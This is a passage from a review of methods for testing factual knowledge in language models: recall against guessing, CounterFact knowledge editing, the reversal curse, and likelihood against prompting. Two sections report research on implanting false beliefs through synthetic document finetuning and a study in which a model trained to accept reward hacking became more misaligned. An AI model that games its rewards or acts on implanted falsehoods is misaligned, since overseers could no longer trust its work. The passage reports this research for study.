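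Saynova and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,000 examples of each kind. Exact recall showed a clear peak at the last token of the subject. In guesswork and generic text, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristic guesses no single place was decisive. But the average over a roughly equal mix of the three kinds of fact completion again showed the peak that Meng and colleagues had found. Two thirds of that mix wasn't recall, so an average can look like recall even when most of the answers are guesses.

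They also blocked the last token of the prompt from using information from the subject. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the answer's probability by about 80% in exact recall, 40% in guesswork and 7% in generic text. An earlier study that didn't separate these kinds of prediction had found a 60% drop. For heuristic guesses, the probability hardly fell, which is odd, since guessing from a Japanese name should require information from the name. The drop was small even for name-based guesses alone, and the researchers don't explain why.

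The results support, but don't fully establish, that recall works differently from guessing. The recalled facts are all correct and concern well-known subjects, while the heuristic guesses concern subjects that don't exist. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how familiar the subject is rather than how the model reached its answer. A better test would use well-known people whose names hint at the answer.

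The internal measurements aren't yet reliable enough to classify individual predictions either. A small classifier using the causal tracing results identified the kind of prediction correctly in 72% to 78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 52 of 250 recalled facts as heuristic guesses.

Earlier research on recall had relied heavily on 1,209 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found a possible cue in 510 of them. Of the 205 facts they could check for name cues, 175 had one. Only 478 of the 1,209 had both a well-known subject and no detected cue. But these checks show only that a cue was available, not that the model used it. For example, "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of Italy" counts as a possible guess even if the model has learned who he is.

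### Rome against Oslo

Suppose a man named Matteo Corradi was born in Rome and a model has seen no text about him. The tester compares the model's probabilities for Rome and Oslo as his birthplace. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Test | Probability of Rome | Probability of the alternative | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matteo Corradi was born in ___ | 0.12 | Oslo, 0.002 | 4.09 |
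| Blank the subject: He was born in ___ | 0.01 | Oslo, 0.005 | 0.69 |
| Swap the subject: Fabio Rinaldetti was born in ___ | 0.11 | Oslo, 0.002 | 4.01 |
| Choose an alternative that shares the cue | 0.12 | Milan, 0.15 | −0.22 |
| Negate: Matteo Corradi was not born in ___ | 0.10 | Oslo, 0.002 | 3.91 |
| Paraphrase: Matteo Corradi is originally from ___ | 0.09 | Oslo, 0.002 | 3.81 |

The model passes the original test easily, although it can only be using the Italian name.

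Blanking out the subject doesn't reveal that the model is guessing. The score falls to 0.69, so most of it must have come from the name rather than the rest of the prompt, but the tester can't tell whether the model guessed from the name or used it to recall a stored fact.

Swapping in an invented man with another Italian name, Fabio Rinaldetti, does expose it. There is no fact about him to recall, yet his score is almost the same as Corradi's. A model that had stored Corradi's birthplace would probably also score Rome above Oslo for Rinaldetti, so the tester has to check whether Corradi's score is clearly higher. If it is, an Italian name alone can't explain the result, but a more specific association still could, as with Nina Schopenhauer.

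Using Milan as the alternative also exposes the guess, because the name suggests both cities and the model now fails. If the model passed, the name's Italian sound alone couldn't explain the result. But it could still have passed by luck, since guessing would get about half of such items right, or because it gives Rome a higher probability than Milan whatever the subject, which the tester can measure by blanking out the name. It might also have passed because it had seen Corradi's name near "Rome" in text about his work there.

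The negated sentence gives nearly the same score as the original. If negation had reversed the preference, the tester could have ruled out a fixed link between the name and the city, independent of the rest of the sentence. But a model that guesses and handles "not" well could still pass, and Yoon and colleagues show that models often fail this test on facts they have stored.

Paraphrasing the prompt rules out answers that depend on one wording. But the subject's name stays the same, so the model can make the same guess from it every time.

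### Is an educated guess knowledge?

One reply is that a good guess also draws on knowledge. A model that places Corradi in Italy has learned something true about Italian names. Inoshita attributes GPT-4.1-mini's success to "world knowledge", and *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method in which a model infers nationality by recalling famous people with the same name. Someone who meets a Tanaka might think of the Japanese politician Kakuei Tanaka. The model is making a reasonable inference from related facts it has learned.

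The reply is stronger when the related facts are about the subject himself. If a model has learned that Corradi was born in Trastevere and that Trastevere is in Rome, it can deduce that he was born in Rome without having stored that fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models make such deductions without writing out the steps. One example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "United States" simply because her name often appears near those words.

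Yang and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in 4.8 billion documents, and excluded cases where the model might guess the answer without the subject. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts. The best of the 41 models they tested combined two facts they could recall in about 80% of cases when the link between them was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

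A guess from the name is different because the model would make it even if Corradi had been born in Oslo to Italian parents. The guess is based on Italian names in general, with no information about him, so the model will be wrong about people like Daniel Ceccaldi. These errors will barely affect the score on a benchmark that includes few such people.

Whether educated guesses should count as correct depends on the purpose of the test. They can count if the aim is only to estimate how often a model will be right, provided the names in the test are similar to those it will be given in use. A test meant to count stored facts, find where the model stores them, or check that it has lost one has to exclude guesses. For example, if a developer removed everything a model had learned about Corradi, the model would still give Rome a higher probability than Oslo.

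## CounterFact and the reversal curse: testing facts that were put in on purpose

Testers rarely know which real facts a model's training text contained, so it is hard to tell whether the model recalled an answer or guessed it. One way to avoid this problem is to put the fact into the model on purpose. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed single facts inside trained models, so that a model would place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Their dataset CounterFact tests whether such an edit has worked. The new facts are false, so the model is unlikely to have learned them from its training text.

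### How CounterFact scores an edit

Their editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one of the middle layers that their causal tracing had singled out. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table that takes in a vector for the subject and returns a vector with information about it. It searches for the output vector that makes "Paris" most probable after the prompt, then changes the matrix to return this vector for the Space Needle while changing its other outputs as little as possible.

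CounterFact has 21,919 records, each built from a true triple in ParaRel. The false object comes from other facts of the same relation. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about "neighbours", which are other subjects with the same true object. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the Louvre should stay there. With o for the old, true object and o* for the new, false one, the scores after the edit are:

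efficacy score = share of edits with P(o*) > P(o) after the edited prompt

paraphrase score = share of paraphrases with P(o*) > P(o)

neighbourhood score = share of neighbour prompts with P(o) > P(o*)

Meng and colleagues also report the average difference between the two probabilities, in percentage points. These are their results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Average lead of the new object in paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
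|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | −5.0 | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 46.6 | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 28.9 | 70.3% |
| MEND (a second network computes the edit) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 12.2 | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 62.7 | 75.4% |

Efficacy hardly separates the four editing methods. That isn't surprising, since fine-tuning and ROME both raise the probability of the new object after the edited prompt, which is almost what the score measures. The other two scores distinguish the methods better. Plain fine-tuning spread the new object to most of the neighbours, while limited fine-tuning often failed once the wording changed. ROME was the only method here that did well on both scores.

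A model can pass these tests with only a small difference in probability between the two objects. After MEND's edits, the new object beat the old one in about two thirds of the paraphrases, but its average lead was only 12 percentage points. On the neighbourhood prompts, the true object led by an average of only 5 points in the unedited model.

### Passing with a probability of 0.04

An efficacy pass is a relative score above zero, with the old object as the alternative. It says nothing about the rest of the distribution. In this invented example, two edits try to move the Space Needle to Paris:

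| | Paris (new) | Seattle (old) | London | Efficacy | Most probable of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Fails | Seattle |
| Weak edit | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 | Passes | London |
| Strong edit | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Passes | Paris |

The weak edit passes with a relative score of ln (0.04 / 0.03), or 0.29, although it has only made Seattle less probable, not Paris more probable. A model that picks words according to these probabilities would write Paris 4 times in 100, Seattle 3 times, and usually neither. The old object is a natural comparison for checking whether an edit has replaced it, but after the edit it may no longer be the new object's main competitor. A test that used the model's most probable wrong answers, as Ammar Khodja and colleagues do, would compare Paris with London, and the weak edit would fail.

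### What edited models write

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) scores the same edits in three ways on 2,048 CounterFact records. The first is CounterFact's own comparison. The second checks whether the expected answer appears in 20 tokens generated by the model. The third is the share of the answer's tokens that are the most probable next token, given the answer's earlier tokens. The table shows the results for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with edits applied 16 at a time.

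| Editor | Comparison | Generated text | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT (a successor to ROME for many edits at once) | 0.866 | 0.462 | 0.312 |
| New facts placed in the prompt | 0.794 | 0.511 | 0.391 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 0.688 | 0.442 | 0.356 |
| No edit | 0.614 | 0.200 | 0.095 |

MEMIT does better than stating the new facts in the prompt on the comparison measure, but worse on the other two. Which method looks best can therefore depend on the choice of score.

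The unedited model's high comparison score suggests that the figures pool all types of question, including those about neighbours, where the old answer is right. MEMIT's fall from 0.866 to 0.462 therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of its edits failed when the model had to write. The unedited model's score also falls by about 0.41, presumably because it often doesn't write the expected answer about neighbours either. Searching the text also produces false hits. After "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one edited model wrote about the Italian parliament and then added that he was born in Rome, and the program counted "Rome" as the answer.

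Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a bigger drop in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. A common test in later editing research uses "teacher forcing", in which the program feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks at each step whether the next correct token is the most probable one. In their test, the model writes freely until it stops, and another language model judges the reply. On questions that Llama 2 7B Chat had originally got wrong, six editing methods succeeded in an average of 38.5% of cases under this test, compared with about 96% with teacher forcing.

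On CounterFact, the average over all methods and three models fell from 96.5% to 55.7%, and the average for paraphrased questions fell from 40.5% to 28.3%. The size of the drop varied widely by method. For Llama 2, ROME dropped from 99.6% to 83.6%, while GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate store, dropped from 99.8% to 1.3%. So ROME's edits on CounterFact mostly changed what the model wrote, as long as the researchers made one edit at a time. After 1,000 edits in a row on the question-answering data, ROME's success rate was 0.1%.

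Much of the drop came from what the models wrote after the answer. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, the judge accepted 95.4% of ROME's answers when they were cut to the length of the correct answer, but only 47.8% when the model wrote until it stopped by itself. One edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when it should have answered "April 1st". Free generation is a fair test of what a user would get, but it is too strict as a measure of stored facts, because a model can produce the new fact and still fail because of what it writes next.

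Cloze-likelihood tests also use teacher forcing: they score "berra" after "Can" even if the model would never have written "Can". But the summed log-probability includes the low probability of "Can", whereas in the test that Yang and colleagues criticise, a two-token answer whose first token is wrong can still score 50%. Both teacher-forced scoring and scoring of generated text remain in use. *FisherEdit* (2026) introduces an editing method and counts an edit as successful if the new object has a higher average log-probability per token than the old one. *EtCon* (2025) follows Yang and colleagues in judging full replies, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also scores what the model writes.

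### Is it the fact or only the words?

An edited model may write the new object without treating the new statement as true. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits to each model, such as changing the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B wrote the new object in 98.2% of cases, and in 69.4% when the prompt ended in "is not". Unedited models often ignore "not" as well, so this result alone is weak evidence against the edits.

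In a reversed version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues edited the model with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". In 81.5% of cases, the model wrote the object that the edit had denied, which in this example is "English". The edit seems to have tied the name to the word "English" largely regardless of the words between them.

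They also asked edited models whether the new statements were true. Qwen2.5 7B wrote the new object after 93.4% of MEMIT's edits but judged only 37.3% of the new statements true. So for at least 56% of the edits, it wrote the new object but didn't judge the statement true. Most of these edits would probably pass CounterFact's comparison, since the object a model writes is usually more probable than the old one.

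### The old fact may never have been there

The comparison also assumes that the model had learned the original fact. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) had Qwen2.5 1.5B complete 200 CounterFact prompts, and it gave the true object for only 64 (32%). This is a lower bound on the share of facts it had learned, because the model had only eight tokens and may have continued with something true but different. Still, many of the facts are obscure, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure, and a small model may well never have learned them.

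If the model never knew that Darrieux spoke French, an edit that makes "English" more probable adds an association without replacing one. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL preferred the false object in 22.2% of cases before any edit, which suggests that it didn't know some of the facts. Some of its correct preferences must also come from cues, such as a French-sounding name. The efficacy score alone is therefore weak evidence that an edit can overwrite knowledge. Testers could fix much of this by keeping only the records for which the unedited model writes the old object.

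### Deeper tests of implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model also uses an implanted fact and defends it. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit (a newer relative of ROME), and synthetic document finetuning. The last method trains the model on about 40,000 generated articles, papers and textbook passages written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

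To test the implanted false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They didn't ask directly for the baking temperature in these tasks, but the implanted fact should affect all of them. They then challenged the fact by telling the model that its training had included something false, having it look for errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

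AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to it, because the implanted facts were detailed stories that the researchers had to split into many single-sentence edits. Prompting changed how the model did the tasks, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. The documents worked best, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when it had to criticise a text.

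Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states to tell true statements from false ones. These mostly labelled the implanted claims as true and the real facts those claims replaced as false. Other classifiers, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model treats it as false, because the classifier may be picking up quirks of the generated documents, which contain more words for surprise than ordinary web pages.

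These tests come much closer than CounterFact's score to what people usually mean by knowing something. But a model can pass similar tests without having absorbed the claim as intended. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described "reward hacking", such as ending a program before its tests run, as acceptable and useful. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. If it had absorbed the view as intended, it should still have behaved well in other ways after learning to reward hack in later training, as models did when trained with a prompt that allowed the hacks. Instead it became more misaligned than reward hackers that had never seen the documents. The implanted claim was partly a value judgement, so the result may not carry over to plain facts.

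Training details can determine whether an implanted claim shows up outside direct questions. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models stated the claim when asked but often didn't act on it. The researchers made the claim easier for the model to use by leaving ordinary web text out of the training data and dropping a marker from the start of each document.

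### The reversal curse

Meng and colleagues found that their edits work in only one direction. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark doesn't teach it that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same for ordinary training and used log-probabilities to check whether the model had learned the reversed fact even slightly.

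"The Reversal Curse" used facts about invented celebrities, which the models couldn't have learned from earlier text. One group of 30 facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A second group of 30 always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, so the models could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 on all three groups, three times per size, and tested them with prompts that weren't in the training data.

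| Order in training | Correct when the prompt follows that order | Correct when the prompt reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These figures are for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The pattern was the same with other model sizes, a larger dataset and Llama 1. GPT-3 reversed the statement almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, so the models could reverse statements but didn't do so with what they had learned in training.

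GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, showed a similar gap with real people. When asked for a celebrity's parent, it answered correctly 79% of the time, and could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It named the celebrity child from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This result is less conclusive than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

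### What a null difference shows

A model that scored 0% could still have learned a little. The correct names had a log-probability of about −10.5 in most runs, which is a probability of about 0.00003. If training had raised that probability tenfold, the model would still have written something else nearly every time and scored zero. But the correct name's log-probability would have risen by ln 10, or about 2.3, relative to a name whose probability hadn't changed.

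Berglund and colleagues therefore took the 30 facts that the models had learned with the name first. For each fact, they gave the model ten prompts containing the description and averaged the log-probability of the correct name across them. They did the same for a random wrong name from the training data. This gave 30 pairs of averages for each of the 12 fine-tuned models. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference within pairs is larger than chance variation would explain, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the overall distributions of the two sets of values.

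| Size of GPT-3 | Correct name, average of three runs | Random name, average of three runs | Lowest p-value in the three t-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.84 | −10.32 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.56 | −9.98 | 0.11 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.39 | −9.62 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −13.61 | −13.41 | 0.62 |

None of the 24 tests showed a significant difference at the 0.05 level. As far as the tests can detect, the description did not make the correct name more likely. The wrong answers therefore weren't just due to the correct name coming second or to the model preferring a different way to reply.

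A null result doesn't prove that the effect is zero, however. In the first run of the largest model, the correct name's log-probability was 0.19 lower than the random one's (p = 0.81). Working back from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.8 to +1.4, so the correct name could have been up to four times as probable as the random one without the test detecting it. Even a fourfold difference would be tiny compared with what the models learned in the trained order. For the facts with the description first, the largest model wrote the correct name 96.7% of the time, which normally requires a log-probability not far below zero, or about ten higher than in the reversed case.

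The choice of wrong names could also have hidden a small effect. The random name scored slightly higher than the correct one in 11 of the 12 runs, possibly because some random names came from the group trained with the description first, which had taught the models to write those names after a description. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment with Llama 1 7B and one invented person. They scored the same name after the person's own description and after other people's, and found almost no difference. Keeping the answer fixed, as Dong and colleagues' CKA also does, cancels the advantage of a familiar name.

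### Stored in one direction

The null difference doesn't show that the fact is missing from the model. The same kind of model that gave Daphne Barrington no advantage after her description could often produce the description after her name. A tester could use this to answer the reversed question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" has a probability of 0.4 after "Daphne Barrington is" and 0.0001 after "Uriah Hawthorne is", another invented name. A tester who compares only the probabilities of the words after the name, as in partial scoring, would pick Barrington by a wide margin. The model fails the first relative test because it has to predict the name, but passes this one because the name is given. Some models from 2026 can likewise recognise reversed facts that they don't produce.

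Berglund and colleagues also caution that a model may have worked out the reversed fact without this showing in its probabilities, because the model learns to predict what people write.

Part of the explanation is that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, but not for predicting A after B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cites a proof for a simplified one-layer model, in which the probability of the trained order approaches 1 while that of the reversed order never rises above random guessing. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the curse by changing the training data. Their 1-billion-parameter model answered 50% of reversed questions, up from almost none.

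A model that passes in both directions may have stored the fact twice, once for each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to predict missing words anywhere in a sentence, a method that largely removed the reversal curse. The models' internal states looked more like two separate entries than a single shared one. The training helped only when it included predicting the name itself, so these models seem to have learned the reversed fact as well, instead of deducing it from the original.

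## Ninety-five models: ranking statements against asking questions

Edited models often pass a test that compares probabilities but give a different answer when asked. Unedited models show a similar mismatch, and its direction depends largely on their size. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 open-weight models on the same questions in two ways in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*.

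The models had between 0.1 and 104 billion parameters. The 88,910 questions came from ten multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as school science, health and common sense, with an average of about five options each. In the prompted test, the model received the question and the lettered options and had to reply with a letter. In the statement test, it received only sentences that another language model, gpt-oss-20b, had written by combining the question with each option. For example, "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by one of the options. The program scored each sentence separately and picked the one with the lowest perplexity.

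Perplexity turns a text's average log-probability per token back into an ordinary number. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / n)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. A lower perplexity means the text is more probable per token, so the sentence with the lowest perplexity is also the one with the highest length-normalised log-probability.

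Accuracy in the statement test rose slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted results. Instruction tuning made little difference to it. Prompted accuracy started lower, much lower for many small models, but rose steeply with size and overtook statement accuracy. This happened at smaller sizes for instruction-tuned models than for base models.

Some of the small models' trouble with prompting is unrelated to the subject matter. A model that always answers "A" gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, whatever it has learned. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore asks each question with the options in both orders and interprets the prompted score only if the answers are consistent. Bondielli and colleagues used one order per question and counted a reply that named several options as an error.

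They also ran a control on 51 of the models, scoring each option by its probability with the question and all the options in view. Accuracy rose with model size about as steeply as in the prompted test. The two scores correlated at only 0.54, and the lack of a significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58) doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. But the result suggests that seeing the options matters more than whether the tester reads a probability or a written answer.

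*OLMES* includes a middle case, in which the prompt gives base models the question but not the options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% this way and 93.7% when the prompt included the options. The same crossover appeared during the training of a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo. On MMLU, OLMo did no better than chance with the options included until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. After that, its score with the options overtook its score without them, which levelled off. Since these were all base models, the crossover doesn't require instruction tuning.

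### When asking underestimates a model

Small models' poor scores when prompted fit earlier research, which had found probabilities to be the better measure. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probabilities that models gave to "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". They also asked the models which of the two words was more likely to come next. They ran four such experiments on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, using three sizes of Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The further a task and its prompt were from plain word prediction, the less the models' replies agreed with their probabilities.

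Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found much the same for plausibility in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. In their hardest pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the more plausible sentence had the higher probability in 71% to 82% of cases, compared with 95% for human ratings. When prompted to judge plausibility, two of the models, Falcon and MPT, did no better than chance with any prompt. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, one prompt was more accurate than the probabilities (84% against 73%), but another, which defined plausibility and then asked for a yes or no, scored 50%, which is chance.

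In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) explain the gap by analogy with children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question. To answer a question about a sentence, a model has to interpret the question and reply in the required form, as well as apply what it has learned. Hu and Frank found that these extra demands lowered scores most in models with fewer parameters and less training.

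Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested grammar in 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Probabilities did better than prompting in models below 70 billion parameters, but worse from 70 billion up. Even when both methods have high accuracy, one can't simply replace the other, because they often disagreed about individual items, with a kappa of only about 0.25.

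In newer models, prompting can outperform probabilities at smaller sizes. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models with up to 35 billion parameters on pairs such as "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY", where the context determines which word should be stressed. Probabilities gave better-than-chance accuracy for every model, but asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between the two sentences gave up to 95.3% accuracy, well above its result from probabilities. Even the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did much better with one of the two prompts than with probabilities.

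Pasternak suggests that models rarely write emphasis of this kind unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison noisy. When he replaced the capitals with random strings of symbols, accuracy fell for both methods, but it fell less when both sentences were in the prompt.

Hu and Levy's warning that a wrong reply doesn't show that a model lacks the information still holds, especially for small models and base models. Their broader finding that probabilities work better no longer holds for large models. They also tested knowledge of language rather than facts, and Kauf and colleagues tested knowledge of which events are plausible, which is only a little closer to factual knowledge. Neither study tested whether a model had learned a fact such as the capital of Australia.

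### What instruction tuning changes

Bondielli and colleagues think that a model's preferences among statements change only slowly, while size and instruction tuning make it better at turning those preferences into answers. The similar statement scores of base and instruction-tuned models support this. But getting better at turning preferences into answers can't explain the whole result. If a model only reported the statement to which it assigned the highest probability, its prompted accuracy could never exceed its statement accuracy. The largest models exceed it by a wide margin, so they must be using something that the ranking of statements doesn't capture. They may be comparing the options with each other or drawing on learned facts that the statement format doesn't bring out.

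Instruction tuning can also change what a model produces when the prompt stays the same. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked for the areas of 100 places with prompts such as "The area of X is". They sampled each model 8 to 12 times, took the most frequent answer and counted it as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

| Model | Base, most frequent answer correct | Instruction-tuned, same kind of prompt | Base, correct at least once | Instruction-tuned, correct at least once |
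|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 90% | 87% |

The last column comes from chat prompts, but Gemma 3 27B's most frequent answer was correct about equally often with or without the chat format (59% with it). The loss therefore doesn't come only from the chat format. It depends heavily on how the developer tuned the model, since Gemma 2 27B lost 8 percentage points and the similarly sized Gemma 3 27B lost 30.

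Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned", which goes further than their evidence supports. If tuning makes a model repeat one answer more consistently, a correct answer in second place will rarely appear in a dozen samples, even though the model still gives it some probability. A relative test could check this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the true area and a wrong one.

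The results are also compatible with Bondielli and colleagues' flat statement scores. Tuning could make many true answers less probable without changing how they rank among four or five listed options. In Kauf and colleagues' data, tuning also mostly didn't affect the comparison of probabilities. The largest change was on the nanny-type pairs, where Mistral dropped from 82% to 73%. Scores fell more consistently after tuning in Wu and colleagues' tests with lists of facts, so the effect on likelihood tests seems to vary with the model and the format.

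### Small gaps between long sentences

Bondielli and colleagues also report that, for most models, the average difference in perplexity between the first and second choice is close to zero. They take this as a sign that the models' preferences are weak. But perplexity averages over the whole sentence, and most of the sentence is the same for every option. For two statements with n tokens each,

ln(perplexity of the alternative / perplexity of the true statement) = relative score / n

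A small difference in perplexity can correspond to a large difference in probability. Suppose the sentences each have 20 tokens and the true one has a perplexity of 10. If the true answer is twice as probable as the alternative, the alternative's perplexity is 10.35. If the true answer is a hundred times as probable, the alternative's perplexity is still only 12.6.

This dilution doesn't change which of two equally long sentences scores higher, so it can't by itself explain the low statement accuracy. But when the answers differ in length, averaging can reverse their order, because easily predicted tokens raise a longer answer's score. On BEAR, averaging tended to lower accuracy. Bondielli and colleagues compared the length of each statement with the length of its own question and answer, but they don't report how much the statements for one question differ in length. Ranking errors caused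 by such differences could keep scores low even for large models that have learned the facts.

Words after the answer can also add noise. Kauf and colleagues used the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary, but not if the text has only called her a cute child. When they scored only the word "beak", its probability was higher in the sensible context in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When they scored the whole sentence, this fell to between 76% and 84%, because once the beak has appeared, a model can predict the yellow tail fairly well in either context. Many of Bondielli and colleagues' statements avoid this problem because they end with the answer, but a question with a blank in the middle has words after the blank.

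### Wording and the choice of questions

Bad rewriting is a less likely explanation for the low statement scores. In a sample of 900 items, two other language models rated 99% of the statements as keeping the meaning of the question and answer. One also classified the statements for a question as sharing the same sentence structure in 95% of cases. But these checks don't establish that the sentences sound natural. Few people would write "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", and Pasternak's results suggest that comparisons of probability work less well when the text is unusual. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that competition between surface forms also remains possible.

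The choice of datasets probably matters more. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, gave eight multiple-choice datasets to 22 models. They either showed the options and scored the letters, or left the options out and scored the text of each one. These are the average accuracies on five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Options shown | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.1% | 62.6% |
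| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (how to do everyday tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Seeing the answer options helps a model most when the question asks for a comparison, as in "Which of the following is …?", or when one option is "None of the above". It hurts performance when the task is to continue a text. In *OLMES*, even Llama 3 70B got its best HellaSwag score without seeing the options. Bondielli and colleagues used ARC, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but not HellaSwag or PIQA. With more continuation tasks, prompting might have overtaken the statement test later or by less.

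Questions that require reasoning rather than stored facts can't explain the whole pattern. MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the two datasets that rely most on reasoning, make up only 17% of the questions, and the other datasets show broadly the same trends. But more than a quarter of the questions test common sense, and none of the datasets consists of plain fact triples. The closest is probably SciQ, a set of science questions. The statement test did well on SciQ, with accuracies between 65% and 85%, and prompting overtook it only at larger model sizes than on OpenBookQA. Statement ranking may therefore work better for simple facts, though one dataset is weak evidence, and SciQ's wrong answers may just be easier to rule out.

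The comparison also provides little evidence about two common kinds of model. Bondielli and colleagues set out to exclude reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but their list includes two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts. In Pasternak's tests, mixture-of-experts models did worse than smaller ordinary models from the same family, especially when prompted, so including more of them might have made the prompted curve less steep.

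### Models that hide their probabilities

All 95 models have public weights, so a tester can compute the probability each one assigns to any sentence. Commercial services have often withheld the probabilities the test needs. Schott and colleagues could not include GPT-4 in their 2023 comparison because OpenAI's service did not provide its token probabilities at the time. For GPT-3, the service listed only the five most probable next tokens. Later that year, OpenAI stopped providing the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In 2025, Song and colleagues still described such scores as inaccessible for most commercial models.

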